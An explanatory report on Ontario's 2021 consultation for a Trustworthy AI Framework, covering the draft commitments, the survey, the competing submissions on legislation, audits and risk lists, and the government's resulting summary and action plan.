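# Ontario's 2021 consultation on a Trustworthy AI Framework and its three commitments

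## What Ontario proposed and how it consulted

From 7 May to 4 June 2021, the government of Ontario, Canada's most populous province, asked the public how it should govern its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). It was drafting a Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework, a set of rules and guidance for AI in public services, and proposed three draft commitments. The first was "No AI in secret", the second was "AI use Ontarians can trust", and the third was "AI that serves all Ontarians". Each commitment came with three possible actions. People could rank the actions, comment on them, or submit a longer response.

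The Ontario Digital Service, the unit responsible for the province's open data program and then part of the Treasury Board Secretariat, ran the consultation. The Ontario Human Rights Commission sent its *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) to the unit's head, Hillary Hartley. Two Toronto research bodies, the Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute, addressed their *Response to Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) to Peter Bethlenfalvy, who was Minister of Finance, President of the Treasury Board and Minister Responsible for Digital and Data Strategy. By late September an associate minister, Kaleed Rasheed, was in charge of digital government, as Reevely (2021) reported in *To set rules for AI in government*.

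### Groundwork, 2019 to 2021

The government had already drafted early guidance on algorithms and AI, drawing on a public event on open data it held in 2019. In June 2020 it posted the guidance for comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. These "alpha" documents, named after the software term for a first rough version, consisted of principles for ethical use and accompanying transparency guidelines.

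The Government of Ontario's *AI Principles* had six points. Officials would disclose their use of automated decisions and give the people affected meaningful information about the logic behind them. They would name a person or body accountable for a system's results before launching it, and designers would build in a way to stop it. The document left the definitions of "good" and "fair" "intentionally vague" so that designers would think about everyone a system might affect.

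Commenters wanted more precise wording. They pointed out that the drafts never defined AI or machine learning, and asked whether computing a risk score for someone counts as an automated decision. They asked how often audits would happen, since the principles called for them only "periodically." They also objected to the statement that government systems "should align" with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, because government has to comply with it.

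The government concluded from all this that people needed clearer guidance on responsible use, and in the Open Government Partnership's *Action plan* (2021) it gave this as its reason for choosing trustworthy AI as the theme of its next open government plan. The partnership, which Ontario joined in 2016, is an international body whose members publish plans for more open government, drawn up with civil society. In January 2021 the government had also widened its internal directive on open data to cover algorithms, and it added algorithms to its public data catalogue.

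On 30 April 2021, a week before the consultation opened, the government released its first Digital and Data Strategy, as McIntyre (2021) reported in *Ontario unveils digital and data strategy after two years of consultations*. Most of *Ontario's Digital and Data Strategy*, by the Government of Ontario, covers topics other than AI, such as broadband, digital identity and a new data authority. But a short passage promises the province's first AI framework, with "beta" guidelines and principles to follow that spring. The consultation followed that spring, and the Government of Ontario's *Summary* of the open government plan it filed in September still refers to the guidance as "alpha".

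### The government's case

In the strategy, the government promoted Ontario as the birthplace of modern AI, citing work at the University of Toronto more than 30 years earlier, and said the technology could make public services faster and better. It also named discrimination, surveillance and threats to privacy as growing risks once machines make key decisions. Its stated aim on the consultation's web page, the Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021), was to "minimize misuse and maximize benefits".

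The Ontario government proposed to start by writing guidelines for its own use of AI and to address private companies later, except where they sell to government. It would develop the guidelines in public, following the principles of the Open Government Partnership, and the resulting actions would also serve as Ontario's 2021–2022 action plan for the Partnership. The approach would be risk-based, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm. The government argued that strict rules for the riskiest uses would win public confidence in AI as a whole.

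Ontario proposed starting with guidelines and said only that officials might later make recommendations about legislation. Much of the argument in the submissions was about that choice.

### AI, algorithms and automated decisions

The government's proposal used "AI" and "algorithm" more or less interchangeably, although they mean different things and a rule about one can fail to cover the other. The most careful definitions from the consultation are in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation* (2021). The commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, oversees privacy and access to government records in the province.

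An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem. It can run on a computer, but it can also take the form of a spreadsheet or a piece of mathematics. Kosseim gives the example of checking an application for a government benefit against fixed criteria, which she would call an algorithm but probably not AI.

She describes AI as computation that analyses data using a generalized model of the world and produces outputs that affect something outside the computer. People can write the model by hand, or a program can build it statistically from training data, which is called machine learning. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has a machine learning model that uses past emergency visits, weather patterns and scheduled events nearby to predict how many patients will arrive on a given day.

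Automated decision-making is defined by its purpose. Kosseim uses the federal government's definition, which covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. The Ontario Human Rights Commission gave a troubling example from the Peel District School Board, which used an algorithm to vet teaching applicants. A 2020 review for the Minister of Education found that the algorithm selected candidates who resembled earlier successful hires, and that it appeared to screen out qualified racialized candidates.

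Read literally, the slogan "No AI in secret" covers the hospital's forecast, which is AI but isn't used to decide anything about a particular patient. It leaves out the benefit office's check, which may determine whether someone can pay the rent but is probably not AI. The actions listed under the slogan mention algorithms, however, and would plausibly cover both. It was also unclear whether hospitals and school boards counted as "government" for the Framework's purposes.

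### The three commitments and nine actions

The government gave each commitment a problem statement and a "future success statement", a sentence describing what the world would be like if the government met the commitment.

For "No AI in secret", Ontario reasoned that people cannot trust AI in government unless they know about it. Government therefore had to be open about how, when and why it uses these tools, so that people could act on any bias. Success would mean that the government is transparent about using algorithms "to process applications" and that people can contest a decision if there is an error. This is much narrower than the slogan, because it leaves out uses that don't involve applications, such as facial recognition by police.

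For its commitment to "AI use Ontarians can trust", the government started from the principle that whoever builds, buys or uses AI must put guardrails in place before it is used. The government would consider the commitment met if officials assessed AI in government services for risk and a framework of "world-leading best practices" mitigated any harm.

"AI that serves all Ontarians" has the broadest problem statement of the three commitments. It states that as more of government adopts AI, the technology must not reinforce discrimination, expand harmful surveillance or threaten privacy, so government should demand high standards from vendors and give people clear ways to challenge outcomes. The success statement describes government AI that serves the public good and an alternative process for anyone who would rather avoid it.

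The actions are more concrete. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, a national rights group, copied them out as headings in the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021), which preserves wording that the government later edited. In condensed form, the nine were:

| Commitment | Action | Detail the government gave |
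|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | Be open about algorithms whenever the government uses them in dealing with the public | Rules requiring notice that a person is dealing with a machine, or that an algorithm is making a decision about them |
| No AI in secret | Create accountability by giving people rights to address biases in AI | Rights to explainability, to contest and to opt out |
| No AI in secret | Make clear how Ontario collects data for use in algorithms | Options for changing collection notices, so that people learn when their data helps develop decision-making algorithms |
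| AI use Ontarians can trust | Recommend updates to Ontario's rules, laws and guidance on AI | Including whether to adopt a risk-based approach |
| AI use Ontarians can trust | Assess whether to use an algorithmic assessment tool | To measure risk, security and quality |
| AI use Ontarians can trust | Set up processes for continuous testing of algorithms for bias and risk | Including whether audits or human oversight are necessary |
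| AI that serves all Ontarians | Embed equity and inclusion by requiring organizations to mitigate potential harms | Data set requirements, documentation for traceability, accountability provisions |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | Assess whether to prohibit AI in certain uses | Where vulnerable populations are at extremely high risk |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | Develop a standard for "trustworthy AI" with sector leaders and civil society | Including a process to certify vendors |

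In two of the nine actions, the government promised only to "assess whether" to do something, and in a third it promised recommendations. It could have carried out all three in full without changing how any ministry uses AI. Under "AI use Ontarians can trust", the government wrote in the problem statement that a risk-based approach "will ensure public confidence", but in the action below it left open whether to have one.

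One of the later edits changed the meaning. In the civil liberties association's copy, the proposed rights begin with a "right to explainability". The Government of Ontario replaced this with a "right to plain language" when it published the survey results. The privacy commissioner also discusses the right to explainability in her comments, so the association almost certainly copied it correctly. A right to explainability obliges the government to account for how a system reached its result, which a letter in plain language may not do.

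The definitions of the commitments also circulated in two versions, and Kosseim quotes both without commenting on the difference. In her introduction, "No AI in secret" means people will know when, why and how the government uses algorithms, and what their rights are if harm occurs. In her section heading, it means government use of AI is "always transparent, fair, and equitable". The other two commitments vary in the same way. For example, "AI that serves all Ontarians" is a promise of economic and social benefit in the introduction, but in the heading it is a promise that government AI "reflects and protects the rights and values of Ontarians".

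Both versions seem to be the government's own. The Ontario Human Rights Commission reproduces the wording of Kosseim's headings as the consultation's official commitments, and Law Times paraphrased that wording in *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The wording in her introduction was still in use in May 2023, when Global News described the framework in nearly the same words. The Canadian Association of Research Libraries (CARL, 2021) used both versions. Its survey answers echo the headings' wording for "No AI in secret" and the introduction's wording for the other two commitments.

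The Law Commission of Ontario mentioned a "companion survey" alongside the consultation's web page on launch day, so perhaps one version came from the page and the other from the survey. CARL mixed the two versions, which makes it hard to tell which was which, and the government's page now carries neither. Respondents were therefore not all answering the same text. Some read a promise to tell people their rights, while others read a promise of fairness and equity that did not say what people would be told.

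### How the government consulted

Ontario consulted mainly through an anonymous online survey that anyone could take, according to the Ontario Digital Service's *Developing Ontario's Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey Dataset*. Under each commitment, respondents ranked the three actions from 1 (most important) to 3 (least important). They could then use text boxes to suggest actions the government had missed.

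A forced ranking of three items shows which one people would put first, but not whether they wanted all three or none, or whether their last choice under one commitment mattered more to them than their first choice under another. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association refused to rank for roughly this reason, worrying that the government might drop whatever came second or third. CARL ranked the actions but added that all of them were necessary.

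The Government of Ontario warns in a note to its *Responses to Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey* (2022) that unclear questions may have made some of the rankings at the end of the survey unreliable. If the survey followed the order of the commitments, the suspect rankings are those for "AI that serves all Ontarians", which include the question of banning some uses outright.

Organizations and individuals could also email papers and reports to the AI team, and most of the detailed arguments came that way. Community groups hosted virtual events where people could talk to staff. At one of them, Civic Tech Toronto's *A framework for trustworthy AI use in Ontario* (2021), Amy Bihari and Cara Scarfone of the Ontario Digital Service presented the proposal to a volunteer technology group on 18 May.

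A panel of six people from outside government oversaw the process and advised on how to involve more of the public. On its recommendation, staff contacted marginalized and vulnerable groups directly. They also asked the Anti-Racism Directorate, the Ministry of Indigenous Affairs and the Accessibility Standards Advisory Council to suggest participants. The government reported to the Open Government Partnership that 30 groups took part and that there were five public-facing meetings. The areas it listed included law, privacy, academia, health equity, accessibility and rural Ontario.

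In the same filing, the government concedes that there were "populations we were unable to reach", without naming them, and says that consultation would continue. It blames the pandemic for the shortage of in-person meetings, which is reasonable for the spring of 2021. But the survey, the virtual events and the emailed submissions all required an internet connection. A week before the consultation opened, the government had cited a 2020 study in which 39% of Ontarians with low incomes had no internet at home, compared with 1% of those with high incomes. People with low incomes are also the most likely to apply for the benefits that an algorithm might one day assess.

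## What the submissions argued and where they disagreed

Lilian Bahgat, who works with low-income clients as review counsel at a legal aid clinic at the University of Windsor, raised the same problem of access. Law Times quoted her as saying that the province's push to move courts and tribunals online had left most of the clinic's clients behind because they had unstable data plans or lacked the devices or skills.

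The organizations that wrote at length mostly welcomed the three commitments. Their arguments were about how to hold the government to them.

### The case for legislation

The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's main law reform agency, submitted the most complete plan. In *Ontario’s Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), it asked the government for six public commitments and four first steps. Above all, it wanted the Framework to be an act of the legislature with regulations under it. It argued that ethical guidelines are vague and work only if officials choose to comply. A law puts the same duties on every ministry and agency it covers, and a government that wants to weaken it has to do so publicly in the legislature.

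The commission also wanted the government not to buy, operate or deploy any high-risk system until the law was in place, with no exemption from the new rules for systems already running. It based its definition of high risk on the list in the European Commission's proposed AI regulation of April 2021, which includes hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts, and added child welfare investigations, housing decisions and fraud detection. The commission thought the rules would lose credibility if the government launched a risky system while still writing them.

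The Law Commission of Ontario asked for a mandatory AI register, a public website that documents the systems a government uses, so that outsiders could check that there is "no AI in secret". It also wanted officials to publish their impact assessments, and suggested adapting the federal government's questionnaire. Federal officials planning an automated decision system answer about 60 questions on the project, its effects and their plans for limiting harm. Their answers determine the system's impact level, which in turn determines how much peer review, notice and explanation it needs.

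The commission cared a great deal about who would have to follow the rules. It wanted the Framework to cover police, courts, tribunals and municipalities because cities, police services and child welfare agencies elsewhere had deployed some of the riskiest systems. American police and courts adopted such tools before anyone regulated them, and a backlash followed. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers most federal departments but leaves out criminal justice, and nothing equivalent covered bodies under provincial jurisdiction. The commission's remaining recommendations were for an expert task force, continuing public participation, national standards and published measures of progress.

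In the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, Chief Commissioner Ena Chadha also asked for legislation, but she called for "caution" in the meantime instead of a freeze. She wanted an independent body to monitor systems for discrimination, with the power to address systemic problems and hold the government accountable. One of her examples shows why individual complaints might not be enough. Suppose police score people's risk partly by how often officers have stopped them. If officers stop racialized people more often because of profiling, that profiling becomes evidence of danger in the score, even though each person's stops may be counted correctly.

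Chadha pointed out that organizations are already liable for discriminatory effects, even when an outside company built the tool. But someone has to notice the discrimination first, and a teacher turned down by the Peel school board's hiring algorithm might never have learned that the board used one.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association focused on the gap between having a right and being able to use it. It argued that notices should be prominent and tell people how to complain or appeal, and that people should have a legal right to an explanation, to human intervention and to opt out of automated decisions. It also argued that information people must provide to get a benefit should not be reused unless they opt in. The association would allow exceptions to the opt-out, including cases where the law prescribes automated decision-making. That exception is broad when the decision-maker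 is a government, because a government with a majority can usually pass such a law.

The human rights commission acknowledged that the Law Commission's earlier reports informed its recommendations, and the civil liberties association cited one of those reports. The three organizations therefore did not reach their positions independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

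### The case for pilots and audits

The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute noted that few governments had regulated AI and that there was no simple test for which of Ontario's many algorithms counted as AI. They therefore advised the government to put off an all-purpose definition and try the Framework on a few well-defined, high-stakes decisions, perhaps in policing, health or criminal justice.

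They wanted regular audits of systems in use that measured several outcomes. If schools used AI to improve education, auditors should examine test scores, engagement, graduation rates, mental health and later employment, and compare the results by gender, race and language. An auditor who looked only at test scores could approve a tool that raised the average while driving weaker students out.

Fairness has the same difficulty. The institutes cited research showing that a system can't in general satisfy every definition of fairness at once. In a made-up example, a tool checks 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups, and 200 claims in group A and 100 in group B are invalid. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the invalid claims, and 80% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 valid claims in group A, or 5%, and 20 of the 900 in group B, or about 2%. An honest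 claimant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. As long as the groups have different rates of invalid claims and the tool makes mistakes, at least one of these measures will be unequal.

The institutes saw this as a reason to track many measures. It also creates a problem for their approach, because somebody has to decide which inequality is acceptable. An auditor can report the numbers but, unlike a legislature, has no obvious authority to make that choice.

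Both the institutes and the Law Commission saw a warning in New York City's task force on automated decision systems, which reported in November 2019. The institutes wrote that the effort largely failed because the participants couldn't agree on what an automated decision system was, and concluded that Ontario shouldn't begin with a general definition. The Law Commission concluded that public consultations need public education to succeed.

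The institutes and the Law Commission each gave the episode no more than a sentence or two. The institutes relied on a magazine article that called it a "spectacular failure", and the Law Commission cited the task force's report and a critical "shadow report". Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Public education won't produce an agreed definition if people disagree because a wider definition would regulate more of what they do. The Law Commission still wanted Ontario to have its own task force.

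### The privacy commissioner's 14 points

Kosseim (2021), in *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government’s Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, took fewer positions. In her cover letter she described her views as preliminary, and she avoided proposing specific policies. In most of her 14 points, she asked the government to clarify what it meant.

Kosseim first discussed how broadly the rules should apply. Broad rules make sense because a person's rights over a decision shouldn't depend on which technology produced it, but narrow rules can be more precise. She thought either was defensible as long as everyone knew which one the government had chosen. She also asked about systems the public never interacts with, such as those used for forecasting or cybersecurity. Some secrecy may be justified in cybersecurity, so the commitment to "No AI in secret" could not apply literally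 there.

The draft action offered people rights to address "biases", but she wanted them to be able to contest any error, including one caused by bad data or a badly built system. The government's own success statement already mentioned contesting a decision "if an error is made", so the draft action's narrower wording may partly have been sloppy drafting. She also wanted people to be able to challenge whether a system should exist at all. Even an accurate, unbiased surveillance system can be excessive. To make such challenges possible, the government would have to publish each system's purpose and evidence that it works.

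Her point about reassessment is the most practical of the 14. She wanted a new risk assessment whenever a system's purpose changed or its effectiveness dropped. Most risk assessments describe a system at only one point in time. Police might assess facial recognition for a few high-security buildings, then extend it to general surveillance elsewhere, and the original assessment would be no use for judging the new risk.

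Finally, she asked for accountability to become a fourth commitment. A ministry can disclose everything about a system and still have nobody responsible for it. She wanted a designated official the public could contact, records of who approved what, rules on when to consult outsiders, and a safe way for staff to report violations. She also wanted independent oversight with the power to audit, so that the people harmed would not have to uncover systemic bias themselves.

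### Rights before risk

The research libraries' association (CARL, 2021) objected to the idea of a risk-based approach, calling it "unsatisfactory" for protecting rights, and wrote that citizens' rights must come first. It didn't develop the argument much, but one could reasonably argue that if protection depends on an official's estimate of harm, people affected by a supposedly low-risk system get less of it, although their rights are the same. The estimate may also be wrong, and some harms can't be undone. CARL noted that people can change a leaked password but not their face or fingerprints.

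One submission suggested a moratorium, or very limited government use of AI, as one option until the public understood its data rights and the threats from AI. It did not say how to judge when the public had reached that understanding. It was also inconsistent, since it accepted rules "based on risk" as a minimum and pointed to the federal impact assessment, which sorts systems by risk.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association supported a risk-based approach, and its version answers much of CARL's objection. It would count harm to fundamental rights as a risk and forbid uses that violate the Charter's values. The association also wanted Indigenous, Black and other communities that regularly face discrimination to help decide where "extremely high risk" begins. Its proposal does not meet CARL's call for a universal right to refuse AI and still get the service, however harmless the system.

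CARL and the Ontario Nonprofit Network both worried about who owns the data, but their answers were incompatible. CARL wanted a statute making each citizen the owner of their data, and contracts requiring vendors to delete it after use. The network, which speaks for the province's 58,000 nonprofits, wanted a public body to own both the AI and the data, much as the public owns parks and schools. Its *Submission on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) called this a "Digital Commons".

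The Ontario Nonprofit Network argued that whoever owns a system decides how it develops and who sees the data. A company that owns the software for deciding social assistance claims has power over claimants and doesn't answer to them. But the network wanted public ownership "exclusively", and it didn't say what that would cost or what would happen to software the government already licenses. Like the Law Commission, it also wanted legislation, along with a way for people harmed by AI decisions to seek redress.

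### Law or guidance

None of these organizations argued that guidelines would be enough. The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute came closest to defending the government's plan to write guidelines first. They warned that conventional regulation could be useless or even counterproductive for a technology that changes so fast. If Ontario had legislated in 2021, it might have set definitions and duties in law before it had any evidence about which ones worked.

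The Law Commission of Ontario had a decent reply. It wanted both legislation and regulations, and a cabinet can change regulations faster than a legislature can change an act. The act would establish the register, assessments, remedies and oversight, which depend little on how a particular model works. The commission also approved of the government's step-by-step approach, so it asked for a promise of a statute rather than a finished one by the autumn. It wanted no high-risk systems until the statute was in place.

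The government could also have argued that existing law already applied to its use of AI. As Kosseim noted, public institutions already had to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and administrative law had long required reasons for decisions. The Law Commission thought existing laws and individual lawsuits could not deal with the risks comprehensively, and it had the better argument. Guidelines can help officials who want to follow them, but the submissions mostly addressed what happens when officials do not follow them.

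### Review before use or audit afterwards

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted a published impact assessment to be a legal precondition for using any AI system. The government had also written that guardrails must be in place before use. The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute wanted money and effort to go into auditing deployed systems instead of "exhaustive, one-time, up-front reviews". They criticized this approach in data governance, where organizations do an assessment at the start and then get very little outside auditing.

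The institutes are right that some faults appear only in use. Kosseim similarly said that a model can perform differently in a new environment. But an audit finds harm after it has happened. In Peel, the review came after the algorithm had vetted applicants. A critical look at the design might have revealed the problem earlier, since choosing people who resemble past hires will tend to repeat past hiring patterns.

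Audits can also miss that a system has a bad goal. The civil liberties association cited Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes American welfare systems that worked as planned. The planners had put efficiency first, and some people lost essential medical support. An auditor who measured the systems' efficiency would have judged them successful. The institutes' many measures would help if one of them captured this kind of harm.

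The two sides' positions overlapped. The civil liberties association also wanted mandatory routine audits, the human rights commission wanted both assessments and audits on an ongoing basis, and the institutes never called for abolishing early review. Kosseim's triggers for reassessment combine the two methods. The institutes were mainly disputing where to spend limited resources, and nobody gave cost figures.

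### The European list of high-risk uses

The European proposal banned a few practices and put stricter rules on a longer list of high-risk uses. The Law Commission of Ontario attached that list to its submission as a baseline for Ontario. The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute called the proposal a bold first step but criticized the list for covering whole domains, such as education, employment and law enforcement, where decisions matter a lot to individuals but AI doesn't always create a high risk of large-scale harm. They preferred to assess risk from experience and keep revising the assessment.

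The Law Commission and the institutes also disagreed about how the list was made. The Law Commission said it was based on practical experience with many systems in many jurisdictions. The institutes thought the process of assessing risk had not drawn on real-world experience and concrete metrics. Neither offered evidence for its account.

The Law Commission's better answer was that the list is only a starting point, since the European Commission expected to add to it. But adding uses doesn't address the complaint that the list is too broad. The Law Commission also used the list for a more drastic purpose than the European Commission intended. In Europe, a high-risk system would be legal if it met certain requirements, whereas the Law Commission's freeze would bar Ontario's government from operating one at all until the new law was in place. Read literally, the freeze would cover AI used as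 a safety component in traffic control or the water supply, and AI that sets priorities for ambulance dispatch. Switching off these systems could be more dangerous than leaving them on.

Still, the institutes also needed a list, because they could not pilot the rules on high-stakes decisions without first saying which decisions those were. They named policing, health and criminal justice, which overlap with the European list. But the Law Commission specifically wanted to prevent pilots on live police systems. A short list that allowed uses to be added or removed would have been a sensible compromise. For a person whose benefits are at stake, it matters little whether the same system also causes harm on a large scale.

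### Who certifies vendors

The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute saw the government's proposed standard and certification process for vendors as an opportunity for a new industry. They wanted a legal framework for independent, private certification bodies, and incentives for entrepreneurs to build tools that verify compliance. They argued that AI is too complex and changes too quickly for conventional regulators to manage alone.

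The two institutes had some interest in the outcome. Schwartz Reisman had recently formed a partnership to support start-ups in regulatory technology, and Vector receives money from industry sponsors, the province and the federal government. These interests, all of which the institutes disclosed in their letter, don't make them wrong.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned that standards are often too weak when the companies that must follow them also write them, and considered self-certification insufficient. It added that civil society groups have far less money and time than industry for the long, technical work of writing standards. CARL went further and did not trust third-party technology companies to review systems for bias.

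The institutes had proposed independent certifiers rather than companies certifying themselves, which answers only part of the objection. If vendors choose and pay the certifier, it has a reason to be lenient, and the institutes didn't say who would pay. Under the human rights commission's reading of the law, a certificate also wouldn't protect a ministry whose system discriminates. Kosseim raised the more basic point that the government first had to work out what it means for AI to "serve all Ontarians". Until it did, a certifier would have nothing definite to test.

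### Who is missing

No 2021 submission from an industry association, a disability organization or an Indigenous organization can be found among those that groups published themselves, though such organizations may well have made some. The government told the Open Government Partnership that people from the accessibility field took part, and that it had posted submissions on GitHub when their authors agreed.

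These gaps still affect the debate. Vendors would have had the most to say about the cost of registers, audits and certification. The Ontario Chamber of Commerce asked the province to balance privacy against business opportunity when it commented on a later bill. The human rights commission and others mentioned people with disabilities, but mostly in lists of vulnerable groups, and nobody explained in detail how an automated assessment might fail a particular disabled person.

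CARL, an association of libraries, made the fullest argument about Indigenous data. It wrote that the United Nations declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples entitles them to sovereignty over their data. Under this principle, it said, communities should keep ownership and control, and governments should use the data only after thorough consultation. Community ownership is hard to reconcile with CARL's own plan for each citizen to own their data, or with the nonprofits' plan for a public body to own it. The Chiefs of Ontario (2024) later published a research paper on AI, with sections on data sovereignty, audits, consultation with First Nations and a right to object to AI decisions.

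## What the government reported and promised

By 7 September 2021, about three months after the survey closed, the Government of Ontario had posted a summary of the consultation online. The summary gave respondents' ranking of the actions and the main themes of their comments. In it, the government also promised actions of its own that fall. The summary addressed readers as "you" throughout, as in "You told us that", but anyone could take the survey, and respondents were not a representative sample of Ontarians.

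### The survey results

Respondents put the three actions under each commitment in this order:

| Commitment | Most important | Second | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | Give people rights to address biases in AI | Be open about algorithms used in dealing with the public | Make clear how Ontario collects data for algorithms |
| AI use Ontarians can trust | Test algorithms continuously for bias and risk | Recommend updates to rules, laws and guidance | Assess whether to use an algorithmic assessment tool |
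| AI that serves all Ontarians | Require organizations to mitigate potential harms | Assess whether to prohibit AI in certain uses | Develop a standard for trustworthy AI and certify vendors |

Respondents may have been reacting to the wording as much as to the subject. Under "AI use Ontarians can trust", the government offered to make recommendations, to assess whether to use a tool, or to ensure that testing processes were in place, and respondents preferred the firmest option. Someone who wanted to ban facial recognition by police could reasonably have ranked a promise to "assess whether" to ban some uses below a requirement to mitigate harm. That promise's second-place ranking is therefore weak evidence about support for bans.

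Neither the summary nor the data catalogue's description of the survey includes the number of respondents or the counts behind the rankings, so readers can't tell whether an action won by a wide margin or by one or two votes.

It is also unclear when the government published the responses themselves. The Ontario Digital Service's *Survey results*, a catalogue entry last validated in July 2021, lists the data as still under review for release. In its September plan, the government told the Open Government Partnership that the raw data were already in the catalogue. But the current catalogue entry gives the release date as 1 December 2022. Perhaps the government had posted an earlier version and withdrawn it. Otherwise, readers of the plan had to wait almost 15 months to check the results. The government published the data with a warning that some rankings may be unreliable, but did not include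 that warning in the summary.

The government didn't explain how it combined individual rankings into an overall order. One common method is to average them. In an invented example, ten respondents rank three actions, A, B and C. Four people rank A first and six rank it second. B and C split the remaining places evenly, so each gets three first places, two second places and five third places. A's average rank is 1.6 and the other two average 2.2, so A leads even though six of the ten people put another action first.

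The method can also change the winner. If A's places stay the same but B has five first places and five third places, with C taking the rest, A still has the best average, at 1.6 against 2.0 for B, but B now has the most first choices. "The most important action according to respondents" could describe either A or B.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association refused to rank the actions. It argued that openness when the government collects data matters as much as openness when it uses the data, since accountability for bias depends on both. No method of counting would resolve that objection. Respondents ranked data collection last under "No AI in secret", so if the government had treated the ranking as a list of priorities, it would have dropped something the association thought the top-ranked action depended on.

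The rankings also can't show that CARL wanted every action, because a respondent who thought an action was worthless could also have ranked it third.

### The themes in the comments

The themes are more informative than the rankings. People wanted to know when the government uses algorithms, automated decision-making or AI, what for, and with what data. They wanted to be able to contest the results and get a human review. They thought a list of the government's tools would help, and they wanted regular audits of systems in use so that risk "doesn't creep in over time". They also wanted an alternative to services that include AI, without a loss of quality.

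The government reported that respondents wanted its staff to fully understand any AI tool they use. Respondents also wanted to be able to check that the government was following its own rules, and they wanted those rules to cover companies that provide services on its behalf. They also wanted incentives for companies to develop ethical tools, which is similar to what the Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute had proposed.

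Some of these themes are hard to turn into rules because the government reported more than one version of them. Near the top of the summary, people want human review to be available "when requested". Further down, they want human intervention when a decision can seriously affect their lives. Review on request helps only people who know they can ask for it. A rule for serious decisions would protect everyone who faces one, but somebody has to decide which decisions are serious.

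The scope of the right to contest also varies. It applies "if harm has been done" in one place, to unfair decisions in another, and to errors in the government's original success statement. If a system misreads an applicant's income but a clerk notices before any payment changes, there was an error but perhaps no harm. A system may also do harm without making an error, by correctly applying a harsh rule. The privacy commissioner had asked for a right to contest any error, but the government didn't say in the summary which version it would adopt.

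The government also didn't say whether each theme came from the survey, the meetings or the emailed submissions, or how many people raised it, so a single letter could have been enough for a theme to be included. It left out most of the disagreement. The closest it came to the Law Commission's proposed freeze on high-risk systems was an uncontroversial wish for the government to "carefully consider" when it should and shouldn't use AI.

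### The quotations

The government introduced its findings on each commitment with a quotation from an unnamed respondent. The one under "No AI in secret" comes from the Law Commission of Ontario and discusses how difficult AI is to explain and why disclosure matters. The government's only change was to add an explanation of "black box" in brackets.

In the submission, the passage is part of the argument for mandatory AI registers and mandatory disclosure of impact assessments. The government ended the quotation just before the Law Commission said that these requirements should apply to all AI systems in Ontario's public sector. The government's own list of themes includes the view that an inventory "would help people understand what AI use really looks like", but it includes no call for a mandatory one and doesn't mention published impact assessments.

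Under "AI use Ontarians can trust", the summary quotes the Ontario Human Rights Commission. The quotation, which begins "Set out in the legislation and Framework", is the third item in a list in the original. The summary omits the first item, a call to enact the Framework in legislation and regulations, so readers can't tell which legislation the quotation means. None of the government's themes includes a call for a law. The closest is a request for "clear rules, processes, and tools", which internal guidelines could satisfy.

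Both quotations are fair but incomplete. The summary does not mention that two public bodies asked for binding legislation, the main point of dispute in the submissions. Only the remaining quotation, under "AI that serves all Ontarians", supports using AI, as a way to understand and improve the lives of vulnerable people.

Replacing the "right to explainability" with a "right to plain language" also affects the survey results, because it changed the wording of the action that ranked first under "No AI in secret". Respondents apparently ranked the action with the original wording, but the government reported the result with the new wording. Readers can't compare the two versions in the summary, because its section headed "Draft commitments and actions consulted on" contains only the problem and success statements. The right was just one of three examples in the action, and the change may not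 have affected the ranking. But anyone who wants to cite the survey as support for a right to an explanation won't find those words in the official results.

### The September action plan

The government ended the summary by promising to share "actions under each commitment in Fall 2021", and said these would form the Framework. On 7 September it filed its open government plan, which ran until April 2022. The plan describes the three commitments as "challenges" that guided its development. The plan's own two commitments are to put the draft AI guidance into practice and to improve the public inventory of AI and algorithms.

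Neither was among the nine actions in the survey, and none of the three winning actions became an action plan commitment. In its summary of the plan, the Government of Ontario also promised a risk-based assessment tool and better ways for people to challenge government decisions made with AI, but gave no dates. Respondents had ranked the assessment tool last under "AI use Ontarians can trust". The government was probably right to promise it anyway, since it can't apply stricter rules to riskier systems without some way of measuring risk.

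Ways to challenge decisions were closer to what respondents had ranked first, but they raised legal problems. In *Accountable AI* (June 2022), the Law Commission of Ontario declined for the time being to recommend a separate right to contest AI decisions. It thought too many legal, technical and operational issues were unresolved, and regulation and reforms to human rights and administrative law were more urgent. It still wanted people to have access to "meaningful remedies".

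The government conceded in the Open Government Partnership's *Guide implementation of Ontario’s Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation* that Ontario had no official guidance on using AI and that its draft documents had "no clear implementation roadmaps". It planned to publish a "beta" version of the principles, consult the public through surveys and focus groups, and write a plan for getting ministries to adopt the principles.

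The inventory held eight entries. According to the Open Government Partnership's *People Focused Refinement of Ontario’s Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms Inventory*, officials described these mostly with fields meant for ordinary data sets and had not yet received any feedback from users. The government added that people in its consultations wanted a clear definition of AI assets, more detail about each system, and "even source code". The government's earlier public summary doesn't include the request for source code.

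| Action plan commitment | Milestone | Dates in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | Publish the "beta" principles on GitHub | September 2021 to October 2022 |
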